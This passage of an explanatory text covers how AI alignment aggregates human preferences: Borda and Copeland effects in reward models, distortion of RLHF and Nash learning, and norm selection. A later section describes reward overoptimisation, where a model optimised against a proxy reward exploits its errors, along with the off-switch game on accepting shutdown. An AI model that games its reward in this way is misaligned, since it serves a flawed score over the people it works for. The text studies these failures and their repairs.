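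The developers then train the language model. If they maximised the learned reward alone, the model might exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For example, a reward model that has come to associate length with quality would give high scores to long, empty replies. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

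average r − λ × KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the trained model's probability of writing each reply, and π₀ is the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model writes more replies that the starting model would rarely write. The developers choose λ, the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Slight differences in reward between replies can therefore greatly change how often the model writes each one when λ is small.

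### The Borda result

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to order in the canteen. Reply A recommends the salad and reply B the pizza. Reply C is a near copy of B with a spelling mistake. Sixty percent of the raters rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score |
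|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (salad) | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B (pizza) | 40% | – | 100% | **1.4** |
| C (pizza, with a mistake) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A reply's Borda score is the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the other replies. In an example with three replies, A beats B by 60 to 40 and also beats C, a flawed copy of B. B still has the highest Borda score because every rater prefers it to C.

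If the reward model can give every reply any score, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues prove this for one prompt, assuming that we know the true share P(y, z) of raters who prefer y to z and that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

average of P(y, z) = average of 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

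where both averages run over the replies z that raters might see beside y. The left side is the share of comparisons that y actually wins, and the right side is the share that the model predicts. If we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every reply. A reply with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

In the example, the fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They reproduce each reply's average win rate but not the individual comparisons. For instance, they imply that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. How much this affects the chatbot depends on λ. Suppose the starting model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. With λ = 1, training changes these figures to 52%, 42% and 6%. With λ = 0.1, the chatbot writes B 93% of the time, although most raters prefer A to B.

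The Borda rule favours replies that are broadly acceptable over replies with narrower majority support. This helps find a compromise, but critics object that it favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before fitting the reward model and discard the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks replies by the number of majority votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins two votes, B one and C none, so taking majority votes first would change the top reply from B to A.

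### Sensitivity to near copies

Without C, A would score 0.6 and B 0.4, so adding the flawed copy of B puts B first. If raters saw no difference between B and C and chose between them at random, B would score 0.9 and A would stay ahead. The spelling mistake has such a large effect because a comparison does not record how much better one reply is. As a result, everybody's slight preference for B over C adds more to B's score than the majority's preference for A over B adds to A's.

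The ranking also depends on how often the copy appears. If developers draw both replies in each pair at random from a language model, A stays ahead as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the replies. That share depends on the language model, not on what raters want.

Exact copies of a reply can also change the ranking, because the same opponent is then counted several times. Suppose reply D recommends soup, and 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to D and 75% prefer B to D. If the pool contains A, B and D, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.15. If it contains D twice, A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.9, so B ranks above A.

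Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, so removing exact copies isn't enough. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix, proposed by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang in 2025, that weights each reply according to how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The two copies of D would share one weight, and if this is as large as A's and B's, A would lead again. Developers still have to decide how to measure closeness.

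The guarantee for this repair applies only when small differences between replies cause only small differences in raters' choices. This isn't true of B and C, because everybody notices the mistake. Even if B and C each get a quarter of the total weight and A gets half, B stays ahead of A, with a weighted win rate of 0.575 against 0.55.

### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model also has to score replies that nobody has rated, so it cannot give each reply an independent score. A simple version scores replies with a weighted sum of fixed features, which restricts the possible rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, place three replies at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. If the feature is length and everybody likes the medium reply best, no weight can rank it above both of the others.

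In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that the fit can rank a pair of replies against every rater's preference, even when each rater's preferences follow a weighted sum of the features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using a small example with one rater and weights of limited size. The next table fills in numbers for this example. The rater's weights are 0.5 and 1, and the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1.

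| Reply | Features | Rater's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the fitted model ranks b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve reply a, which is far from the others, so widening the gap between a and the rest reduces the loss most. The fit does this by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature, with weights of about 0.998 and 0.055, which gives a loss of 1.34. The rater's own weights, rescaled to the same size, rank all three replies correctly but give a higher loss of 1.68.

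When several raters disagree, their disagreement keeps the weights small without an explicit limit, because large weights produce confident predictions, which incur a large loss whenever some raters choose the other reply. A pair of similar replies then has little influence on the fit, even if all raters agree which is better.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, can fail in the same way. They also show that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two replies in every pair are the same distance apart. Even then, the reward may contradict a consistent majority ranking.

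These proofs construct sets of replies and raters for which the fit fails, but they do not show how often this happens. Because a large group of raters will rarely agree completely, Hollender and Kraiczy consider the problem more realistic when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the raters. The reward model could then score one reply above another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

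### What comparisons reveal about welfare

A developer might accept some reversals if the chatbot gave people high utility on average, but the developer can't determine average utility from pooled comparisons. Suppose 20% of raters strongly prefer B and choose it 90% of the time, while the other 80% slightly prefer A and choose B only 40% of the time. B then wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of comparisons, so the pooled data show a tie. But on the Bradley–Terry scale, B's utility is 2.20 higher than A's for the first group and 0.41 lower for the second, which makes it 0.2 × 2.20 − 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 0.11 higher on average.

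If we swap A and B in this description, A has the higher average utility, but the result is still 50 to 50. The developer could not learn which population the raters belong to by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Halpern and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever the chance of choosing a reply is not a linear function of its lead in utility.

Asking each rater twice can reveal some of the missing information. In one of the survey's examples, one reply has a utility of 2 for everybody, while another has a utility of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants broad approval would choose the first reply. With one comparison per rater, each reply wins half the time, just as if everyone were indifferent. If each rater judges the pair twice, independently, the two answers match 61% of the time in the divided population and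 50% in an indifferent one.

Halpern and colleagues report a stronger result for models in which utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population, so the developer can optimise any measure of welfare. The conditions matter because asking each rater about the same pair twice would not distinguish the two mirror-image populations above. In both, 29% of raters would choose A twice and 29% would choose B twice. The developer also has to record which answers came from the same person, which pooled datasets often omit. Response times and questions that ask for the best of three replies could also provide information.

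### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another method gives each reply a probability of being selected instead of a score. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average when raters compare a reply drawn from one set with a reply drawn from the other. In the canteen example, a majority prefers A to each of the other replies, so the maximal lottery always selects A, whether or not C is present.

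The lottery mixes replies when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for Ann, Ben and Cleo. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery selects A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Always answering B would break even against this mixture, because B would gain 0.25 × 40 = 10 points from its 40-point margin over C and lose 0.5 × 20 = 10 points from A's 20-point margin over it. Always answering A or always answering C would also break even.

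Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developers fit a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, without scoring each reply separately. They then train the language model against versions of itself, aiming for a policy whose replies people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Exact copies of a reply do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however small the differences.

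### The worst-case loss of welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility each method can lose. It divides the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility the method achieves. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. With a distortion of 2, for example, users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

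The following bound on distortion assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, with β measuring how consistently raters choose the reply they prefer. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). Nash learning achieves this limit when there is enough data.

| β | Chance of choosing a reply that is better by 0.5 | Distortion of Nash learning |
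|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 5.0 |

The potential loss grows as raters become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. At β = 10, raters choose the better reply about 99% of the time when it is better by 0.5 and more than 99.99% of the time when it is better by 1, so the two cases look almost the same in the data.

RLHF has a higher worst-case loss than Nash learning. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, its distortion grows no faster than β², but for large β it is at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. With such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. If the developers choose the two replies in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF can exceed any bound that depends only on β. In this analysis,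 direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies that raters compare and those that the starting model tends to write. It studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. If the two sets of replies have the same distribution, the distortion of this version is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, in a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β and to the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions, so a thousandfold mismatch would produce about three times the distortion of a tenfold one. Some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but the paper's lay summary describes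 it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Haghtalab, who co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, qualifies the case against RLHF here but does not withdraw the earlier theorem.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse in some populations. Suppose that the raters in the canteen example always choose the reply they prefer, and that the 60% give A a utility of 0.6 and B 0.5, while the 40% give A 0 and B 1. The average utility is then 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. Without a penalty for drift, Nash learning would choose A and RLHF would choose B, so RLHF would do better. With some other utilities that fit the same rankings, A would have the higher average.

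### Repairs proposed in 2026

Nasipuri and colleagues add an adjustment called slack to the linear score of each reply. In the example of the three lengths, a weight of 1 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. Adding slack of 1.001 to the medium reply's score puts that reply first. Their program looks for the smallest total slack that makes the scores match every unanimous preference and every majority preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, the program first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but keeps all the unanimous preferences.

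The adjustments apply only to replies in the data, so they cannot help score a new reply. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and the developer deploys only that part. On Machine Deliberation, a real dataset, the linear part violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model. This reduction is useful, but the guarantee no longer holds for the deployed model.

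A different fix starts from separate estimates of each person's preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that if utilities are weighted sums of features, a builder can maximise total welfare while limiting how much anyone loses compared with random choices.

Suppose an assistant makes two equally common decisions for Ann and Ben. Choosing a spicy dish over a mild one is worth 4 to Ann and −2 to Ben, and choosing a fresh dish over a stale one is worth 1 to each. Compared with tossing a coin, always choosing spicy and fresh gives Ann 1.25 more per decision, on average, and Ben 0.25 less. If the builder requires that neither person do worse than with the coin toss, the assistant can choose spicy at most 75% of the time. At that rate, Ann gains 0.75 and Ben breaks even, so the total gain falls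 from 1.00 to 0.75. Adding their gains requires utilities that are comparable between Ann and Ben, which their choices alone do not provide.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to groups of users. Nash learning protects the average over the whole population, so a subgroup may do badly. The paper's method, GLHF, can give users different lotteries depending on their groups. The groups may overlap, so one person might count both as a parent and as a coffee expert. Using one comparison per user, GLHF approaches the same worst-case bound for each group that Nash learning has for the population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite reply and the limit on drift allows the system to choose it every time, the distortion for that group approaches 1. But the developer has to name the groups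 in advance and know who belongs to them.

### Worst cases and measured losses

Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion, which requires utilities as well as comparisons. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which each person chose the coffee they had rated higher. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst in each run.

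| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances for all options | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With perfectly consistent choices, the theoretical bound is infinite, but the measured losses were modest. With noise added at β = 4, the bound for each group was about 2.07, and GLHF's worst-group distortion on the coffee data was 1.09. In the coffee test without noise, Nash learning improved average welfare but left the worst-off group further behind than giving all four coffees equal chances would have. Its optimal guarantee for the population therefore gave that group little protection.

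Some features of the study kept the losses small or favoured GLHF. Because of the limit on drift from equal chances, no lottery could select one coffee more than about 73% of the time, so even a poor method could not serve everyone the least popular coffee. The researchers also chose the groups after inspecting a reserved part of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. A language model produced the personas' ratings, so their disagreements may not resemble those of real readers.

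Extreme disagreement may also be uncommon, since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights hardly improved predictions of real people's choices between chatbot replies. But the average effect could be small even if a minority had strong objections.

The coffee and sky tests each involved a single choice among a few fixed options, and neither compared Nash learning with ordinary RLHF, so they cannot show which would serve a chatbot's users better. Developers who keep a record of who gave each rating can test for one of the failures directly by counting how often their reward model contradicts a preference that all its raters share.

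## Turning the model into decisions and norms

A reward model or a set of weights only scores options, so an AI system still needs a rule for acting on the scores. When several values matter, different rules can select different options from the same scores, and the most common rule can never select some sensible compromises.

### Five rules for choosing

Suppose the canteen offers three dishes, scored for health and cheapness on scales from 0 to 1. The salad scores (1, 0), the pizza (0, 1) and the soup (0.4, 0.4). If health has a weight of w and cheapness 1 − w, the salad's total is w, the pizza's is 1 − w and the soup's is 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the soup never has the highest total, whatever the weights. But the soup is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other dish is at least as good on both values and better on one.

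| Rule | Choice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise a weighted sum | Salad if w is above 0.5, pizza if it is below | Misses some balanced compromises |
| Put health strictly first | Salad | Ignores cheapness unless dishes tie on health |
| Maximise the lowest score | Soup | Gives up large gains on one value for tiny gains on another |
| Require at least 0.3 on each value, then maximise the sum | Soup | May leave no dish |
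| Obey a spending limit that rules out the salad, then maximise the sum | Soup if w is above 0.6, otherwise pizza | Depends on who set the limit |

Two of these rules protect a minimum, and they behave differently if the kitchen adds noodles that score (0.39, 1). Maximising the lowest score still selects the soup, because 0.4 is more than 0.39. Requiring at least 0.3 on each value admits both dishes, and almost any weights then rank the noodles higher. A requirement of 0.5 would exclude everything on the original menu, so the builder must also specify what happens when no option qualifies. Maximising the lowest score also compares health scores directly with cheapness scores, which makes sense only if 0.4 is about equally bad on both scales.

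Norms instead remove options before the assistant compares the rest. If a norm removes the salad and health has a weight of 0.7, the soup scores higher than the pizza, 0.4 to 0.3.

The soup is also less attractive if the user eats at the canteen every day, because she could alternate between salad and pizza and average 0.5 on each value, which is better than always having soup.

### Several rewards over time

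In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each value, so a week of lunches might earn a total of 3 for health and 2 for cheapness. The builder then needs a rule for comparing such totals.

With fixed weights, the agent can add up its weighted rewards at every step, which simplifies training by reducing the problem to single-objective reinforcement learning. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* does this for each group of users it finds. However, a policy that maximises a weighted sum cannot represent a group that insists on a minimum for every value.

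If the builder wants to protect a minimum, it matters whether the minimum applies to the average or to each occasion. A coin toss between salad and pizza has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), so its lowest average is higher than the soup's 0.4. But salad and pizza each have a lowest score of 0, so the soup does better on any single day. Balance over a month may be enough for somebody watching her spending, but a firefighting robot that is very safe on some days and reckless on others would not be acceptable.

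A minimum on the running total also requires memory. Suppose the assistant wants the lowest total over two days to be as high as possible. After a salad on Monday it should order pizza on Tuesday, and after a pizza it should order salad, though Tuesday's menu is the same either way. Standard algorithms assume that rewards already earned do not affect the best next action. The builder can make this assumption hold by adding the totals so far to the state, but this multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about.

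Another approach is to compute all the Pareto-optimal policies, or a good sample of them, and then choose among them. This lets people see what each compromise would achieve before they commit to a rule.

### Choosing norms by the values they promote

A builder can weigh values once, when choosing the rules that agents must follow, instead of having an agent weigh them at every step. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) presents a method for this and illustrates it with a simple game in which two agents walk to work and one finds rubbish blocking the path. That agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, throw it aside only when nobody is near, or carry it to a bin. The values at stake are civility and timeliness.

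1. Judge the actions. For each value, somebody scores doing an action and not doing it from −1 to 1, as in the road accident example. For civility, using the bin gets 1 and not using it gets 0, because the rubbish does not belong to the agent.
2. Score the norms. An obligation's score for a value is half the difference between those two judgments. A prohibition gets the same score with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a fraction of the obligation's score, here half.
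3. Turn the ranking of values into numbers. The lowest value counts 1, and each higher value counts one more than all the values below it together, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Tied values count the same.
4. Add up. A norm's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the number for that value. A set's total is the sum of its norms' totals.
5. Select the set with the highest total in which no norms conflict and none makes another redundant.

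The second step has an exception for actions that are good to do but not bad to omit, such as giving to charity, which philosophers call supererogatory. If an action is good, the method multiplies the obligation's score by how bad it would be to omit it. An obligation to use the bin therefore scores 0 for civility and a permission scores 0.25, so the method does not require agents to be generous.

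The table gives the scores of seven candidate norms and their totals under three rankings of the values.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total, civility first | Total, values equal | Total, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit throwing aside | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Oblige throwing aside | −0.8 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | **1.20** |
| Prohibit throwing aside | 0.8 | −1 | **0.60** | −0.20 | −1.20 |
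| Permit throwing aside when nobody is near | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | **0.45** | 0.70 |
| Oblige throwing aside when nobody is near | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Permit using the bin | 0.25 | −0.25 | **0.25** | 0 | −0.25 |
| Oblige using the bin | 0 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

If civility comes first, the best set of norms prohibits throwing rubbish aside and permits using the bin, for a total of 0.85. If civility and timeliness are equal, the best set permits throwing rubbish aside when nobody is near. If timeliness comes first, agents must throw the rubbish aside even if it may hit somebody.

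That last result again shows the weakness of a weighted sum, because a large enough gain in punctuality outweighs the harm to civility. Requiring that the chosen norms do not reduce civility overall would rule out that result, and permitting throwing when nobody is near would then score highest, at 0.70.

The numbers in the third step also add information that the ranking does not contain, since putting civility before timeliness does not mean that civility counts exactly twice as much. If it counted 1.5 times as much, the ban and the bin would total only 0.33, and permitting throwing when nobody is near would win with 0.55.

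When nobody can score norms numerically, Serramia Amoros proposes using only rankings. One procedure turns a ranking of values into a ranking of norms, and another turns that into a ranking of sets of norms. This avoids making up numerical ratios, but someone still has to specify which norms promote which values.

### Conflicts and costs

Finding the best set by hand is easy with seven norms but not with hundreds. In both versions of the method, a computer solves a binary integer program, in which each selected norm gets a 1 and every other norm gets a 0. If two norms conflict, their numbers can add up to at most 1. The problem is NP-hard, so some cases may take very long. In a test with 10,000 artificial problems of 500 norms each, the solver finished most in under a second, but some took ten seconds or more.

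Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, add costs and a budget. Their example has five possible rules for an airport border:

- everybody may cross freely
- everybody must register a passport
- everybody must fill in a form
- locals must fill in a form
- visitors must fill in a form

Free crossing supports free movement, which counts 2 because it ranks first, and the other rules support safety, which counts 1. Free crossing conflicts with passport registration and with the form for everybody. Registration and the form for everybody are substitutes, so the program may select at most one of them. It may also select at most one of the three form rules, which cover everybody, locals and visitors. If only values matter, the best sets combine free crossing with either the form for locals or the form for visitors, for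 a total of 3.

This regulation is odd because it lets everybody cross without doing anything else and then makes some of them fill in a form. The program allows it because the solver applies only the conflicts that somebody has entered, and the list says that free crossing conflicts with the form for everybody but not with the two narrower forms. If the list included those conflicts too, free crossing alone would total 2 and tie with passport registration plus one of the narrower forms.

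Costs can also change the result. In the example, the budget is 5, and free crossing costs nothing, registration costs 2 and the general form costs 5. When the program gives equal weight to low cost and to how general the rules are, it selects free crossing. If political trouble with neighbouring countries raises the cost of free crossing to 6, the program selects registration.

Adding up values also favours larger sets of norms. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that replacing a norm with one that supports more important values always improves a set, and so does adding any norm. But three norms for safety would score 3 in total and beat one norm for free movement, which scores 2, even though free movement ranks first. Norms in this model can support values but not harm them, so only conflicts and costs limit how many norms are adopted.

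The methods so far rely on somebody's ratings of actions or norms. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) instead score a norm by what happens when agents follow it. They list the possible sequences of events and average how much each step improves or worsens the situation for a given value. In their driving example, "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety because the car stays safe, and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22 because it can lead to an accident.

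Scoring consequences is attractive because a norm can have effects that nobody foresaw when rating it. But the formula treats all sequences as equally likely, so a rare accident counts as much as a common one. Averaging over steps also makes long journeys look safer. An accident that lowers safety by 0.6 in total lowers the per-step average by 0.3 on a two-step journey and by 0.01 on a sixty-step one. Barez and Torr acknowledge that they assume equal likelihood and say that nobody has tested the formalism empirically.

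### Participatory budgets in Barcelona and Warsaw

Cities face the same kind of selection problem when residents vote on how to spend public money. In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) apply the approach to real votes, selecting proposals instead of norms. They argue that a government should consider its own values as well as the votes, because few residents take part and voters elected the government to represent everybody.

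About 40,000 people took part in Barcelona's process for 2020–2023, which divided €30 million among ten districts. The researchers inferred the government's values from its spending. Social welfare received €403 million of the €2,066 million spent on areas related to values, so its weight was 0.195. Sport received €28 million, so its weight was 0.014. A proposal's alignment is the sum of the weights of the values in its category. For example, a proposal to renew plants and a children's play area counts for both ecology and equality and scores 0.309.

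The program has two objectives, the total number of votes for the selected proposals and their total alignment. The researchers computed every Pareto-optimal selection, because a weighted sum would miss some of them. They then applied two rules from bargaining theory. The Nash rule picks the selection with the highest product of votes and alignment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is meant to pick one that achieves about the same percentage of the maximum on both objectives. The table shows the results for the district of Sants, which had €3.6 million to spend.

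| Selection | Share of the maximum votes | Share of the maximum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the city funded | 60.4% | 24% |
| Most votes | 100% | 86.6% |
| Nash rule | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| Most alignment | 85.9% | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the city's selection came from fitting proposals into the budget more efficiently. The city funded proposals in order of votes until the money ran out, so a few expensive ones used up most of it. Maximising total votes within the budget, without considering values, would have raised alignment from 24% to 86.6%. The Nash rule changed only one project in that selection, replacing a "superblock" with a street pedestrianisation that had fewer votes but a higher alignment score.

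Across Barcelona's districts, the Nash rule achieved an average of 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum alignment. In Warsaw, the averages over 18 districts and a citywide budget were 97.3% and 96.5%. Considering the government's values therefore reduced popular support only slightly in these two cities. One reason may be that residents already tended to favour proposals in the areas their governments spent most on.

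But the alignment scores are a crude measure of values. Healthcare has a weight of only 0.012 in Barcelona, but Spain's regional governments run most health services, so the city's spending is weak evidence of how much it values health. A proposal also gets the same score whatever its size. Redeveloping a square for €1.3 million and pedestrianising a street for €0.2 million both score 0.195 for social welfare, so the scoring favours cheap projects.

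The method can also be hard to explain to voters. The renovation of a sports ground in Sants received 2,890 votes, the second most of any project, but none of the optimised selections included it. The €1.6 million it required could pay for several smaller projects that together had more votes. Some residents may prefer a rule that funds the most popular proposals first, even if the funded projects have fewer votes in total.

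### When the assistant is unsure

All these methods treat the weights as known, but the lunch assistant may know only that one health point is worth either €1 or €2 to its user, with equal probability. Suppose a salad has three more health points than the pizza and costs €4 more. The salad is better by €2 if a point is worth €2, and worse by €1 if a point is worth €1. On average, the salad is better by €0.50, so an assistant that has to decide alone should order it.

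If the assistant asks first, it can order the salad when she values health highly and the pizza otherwise, which raises the average gain to €1. The question is therefore worth €0.50 to her, and the assistant should ask it unless answering would bother her more than losing €0.50. If the salad were better at both rates, her answer would not change the order, so the assistant should not ask.

The assistant could also defer by announcing that it will order the salad unless she objects. If she always objects when she should and never otherwise, this is as good as asking. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, the average gain is 1 − 1.5e, so deferring beats acting alone if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. The robot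 has a reason to let the person do so if it is uncertain what the person wants. That reason weakens if the person often makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot is certain.

When the assistant cannot ask anyone, how cautious it should be depends on the stakes. Ordering the pizza because the salad could turn out €1 worse is too cautious for a lunch, since it gives up €0.50 on average to avoid a small loss. But if there is a 2% chance that the user has a peanut allergy, caution and averaging lead to the same choice. If a severe reaction would be as bad as losing €10,000, that chance is equivalent to an average loss of €200, which no saving on noodles could offset. Caution is most useful when the builder cannot estimate such probabilities and the harm would be irreversible. The assistant can then choose an option that is acceptable under every plausible model, or one that the user can still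 change later.

### Why strong optimisation exploits errors

Uncertainty matters more when an assistant searches through many options. Suppose 100 dishes would suit the user equally well, but the model's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The dish with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error.

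Systematic errors are worse. The weights fitted to the eight lunches were 1.10 per health point and 0.73 per euro. With these weights, the salad scores 1.13, while a bowl of plain raw kale with a health score of 10 and a price of €5 scores 7.35. Every dish in the user's record tasted reasonable, so the model learned nothing about taste. It predicts well on the ordinary menu but fails on dishes like the kale, which a wider search would find.

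Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised replies for the proxy's score and checked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

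When the system generated n replies and kept the one the proxy liked best, the change in the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice as large. For example, if choosing from 10 replies gave the best result, choosing from about 740 would be no better than taking a reply at random. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the loss. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence did not produce a better gold score at the same distance from the starting model, so its effect was similar to stopping early.

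The gold model was only a model, so these curves do not show where real people's satisfaction would peak. But later work has supported the general pattern. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem by training several reward models and acting on a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because their members often share errors. For example, several models of the user's lunches would all score the kale too highly if none of them had data about taste.

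A builder can limit the search to options similar to those in the data, stop optimising when fresh human judgments stop improving, or add rules that apply regardless of the score.

### Norms agreed for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards negotiated for their social roles, such as the role of general-purpose assistant. They think these standards should be more than a safeguard around a preference model.

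They first argue that representing preferences as a utility function leaves out the meaning of a value such as honesty and assumes that people can trade all their values against one another. They accept that learning a reward from people's choices can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. But an assistant that helps with many parts of a person's life will encounter preferences that change over time and conflict across settings, so an instruction to satisfy that person's preferences does not specify which ones to follow.

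Expected utility theory does not help determine which preferences are acceptable, because it requires only that they be coherent. Someone might coherently prefer that the office assistant secretly order the cheapest dish for a colleague she dislikes. A good assistant should refuse because of its role, not because of how strongly the colleague would object.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that adding up many users' preferences confuses what a person wants overall with what she thinks an assistant should be allowed to do. People who want different things may still agree on what to allow. For example, coworkers with very different tastes could all accept that the assistant must not reveal anyone's medical diet. Different systems could also have different standards, so society would not need to agree on one ranking of values for all of them.

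Li (2026) supports this view with a healthcare example in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, but both follow professional principles such as autonomy and justice. Pooling their preferences could hide both the difference in emphasis and the shared principles. A system built for one role would still make mistakes, but it would not be presented as suitable for every setting.

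One reply is that role norms also rest on somebody's judgments, because the people who negotiate them have to decide who takes part, what counts as agreement and what happens if some refuse. Li cites a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules. Developers who write the norms for an assistant's role may therefore leave out what such groups want. But asking everybody to take part could increase existing inequalities because, as Li notes, communities with better institutions for deliberation may get better-aligned systems.

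This reply does not defeat the proposal, because asking "should an assistant do this?" can produce more useful answers than asking "what do you want?", even if the answers to either question must be combined across people. But majority cycles and inconsistent group judgments remain a problem, since they arise for judgments about norms as much as for preferences.

Another reply is that norms leave gaps and can conflict. An assistant that must respect the budget and protect medical information still needs a model of the user's preferences to choose between salad and pizza if both are permitted. If the kitchen asks why the user cannot have the noodles, protecting her medical information may conflict with a norm to prevent allergic reactions. The people who agreed on those two norms have to decide which comes first, or authorise the assistant to ask her before it answers the kitchen.

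## Checking the finished system against the people it models

By this stage, the builder of the lunch assistant has examined its weights, its rule for choosing and its norms separately. Errors can still add up across the steps, so the builder also has to check the finished system's decisions.

### Changing the weights, units and rule

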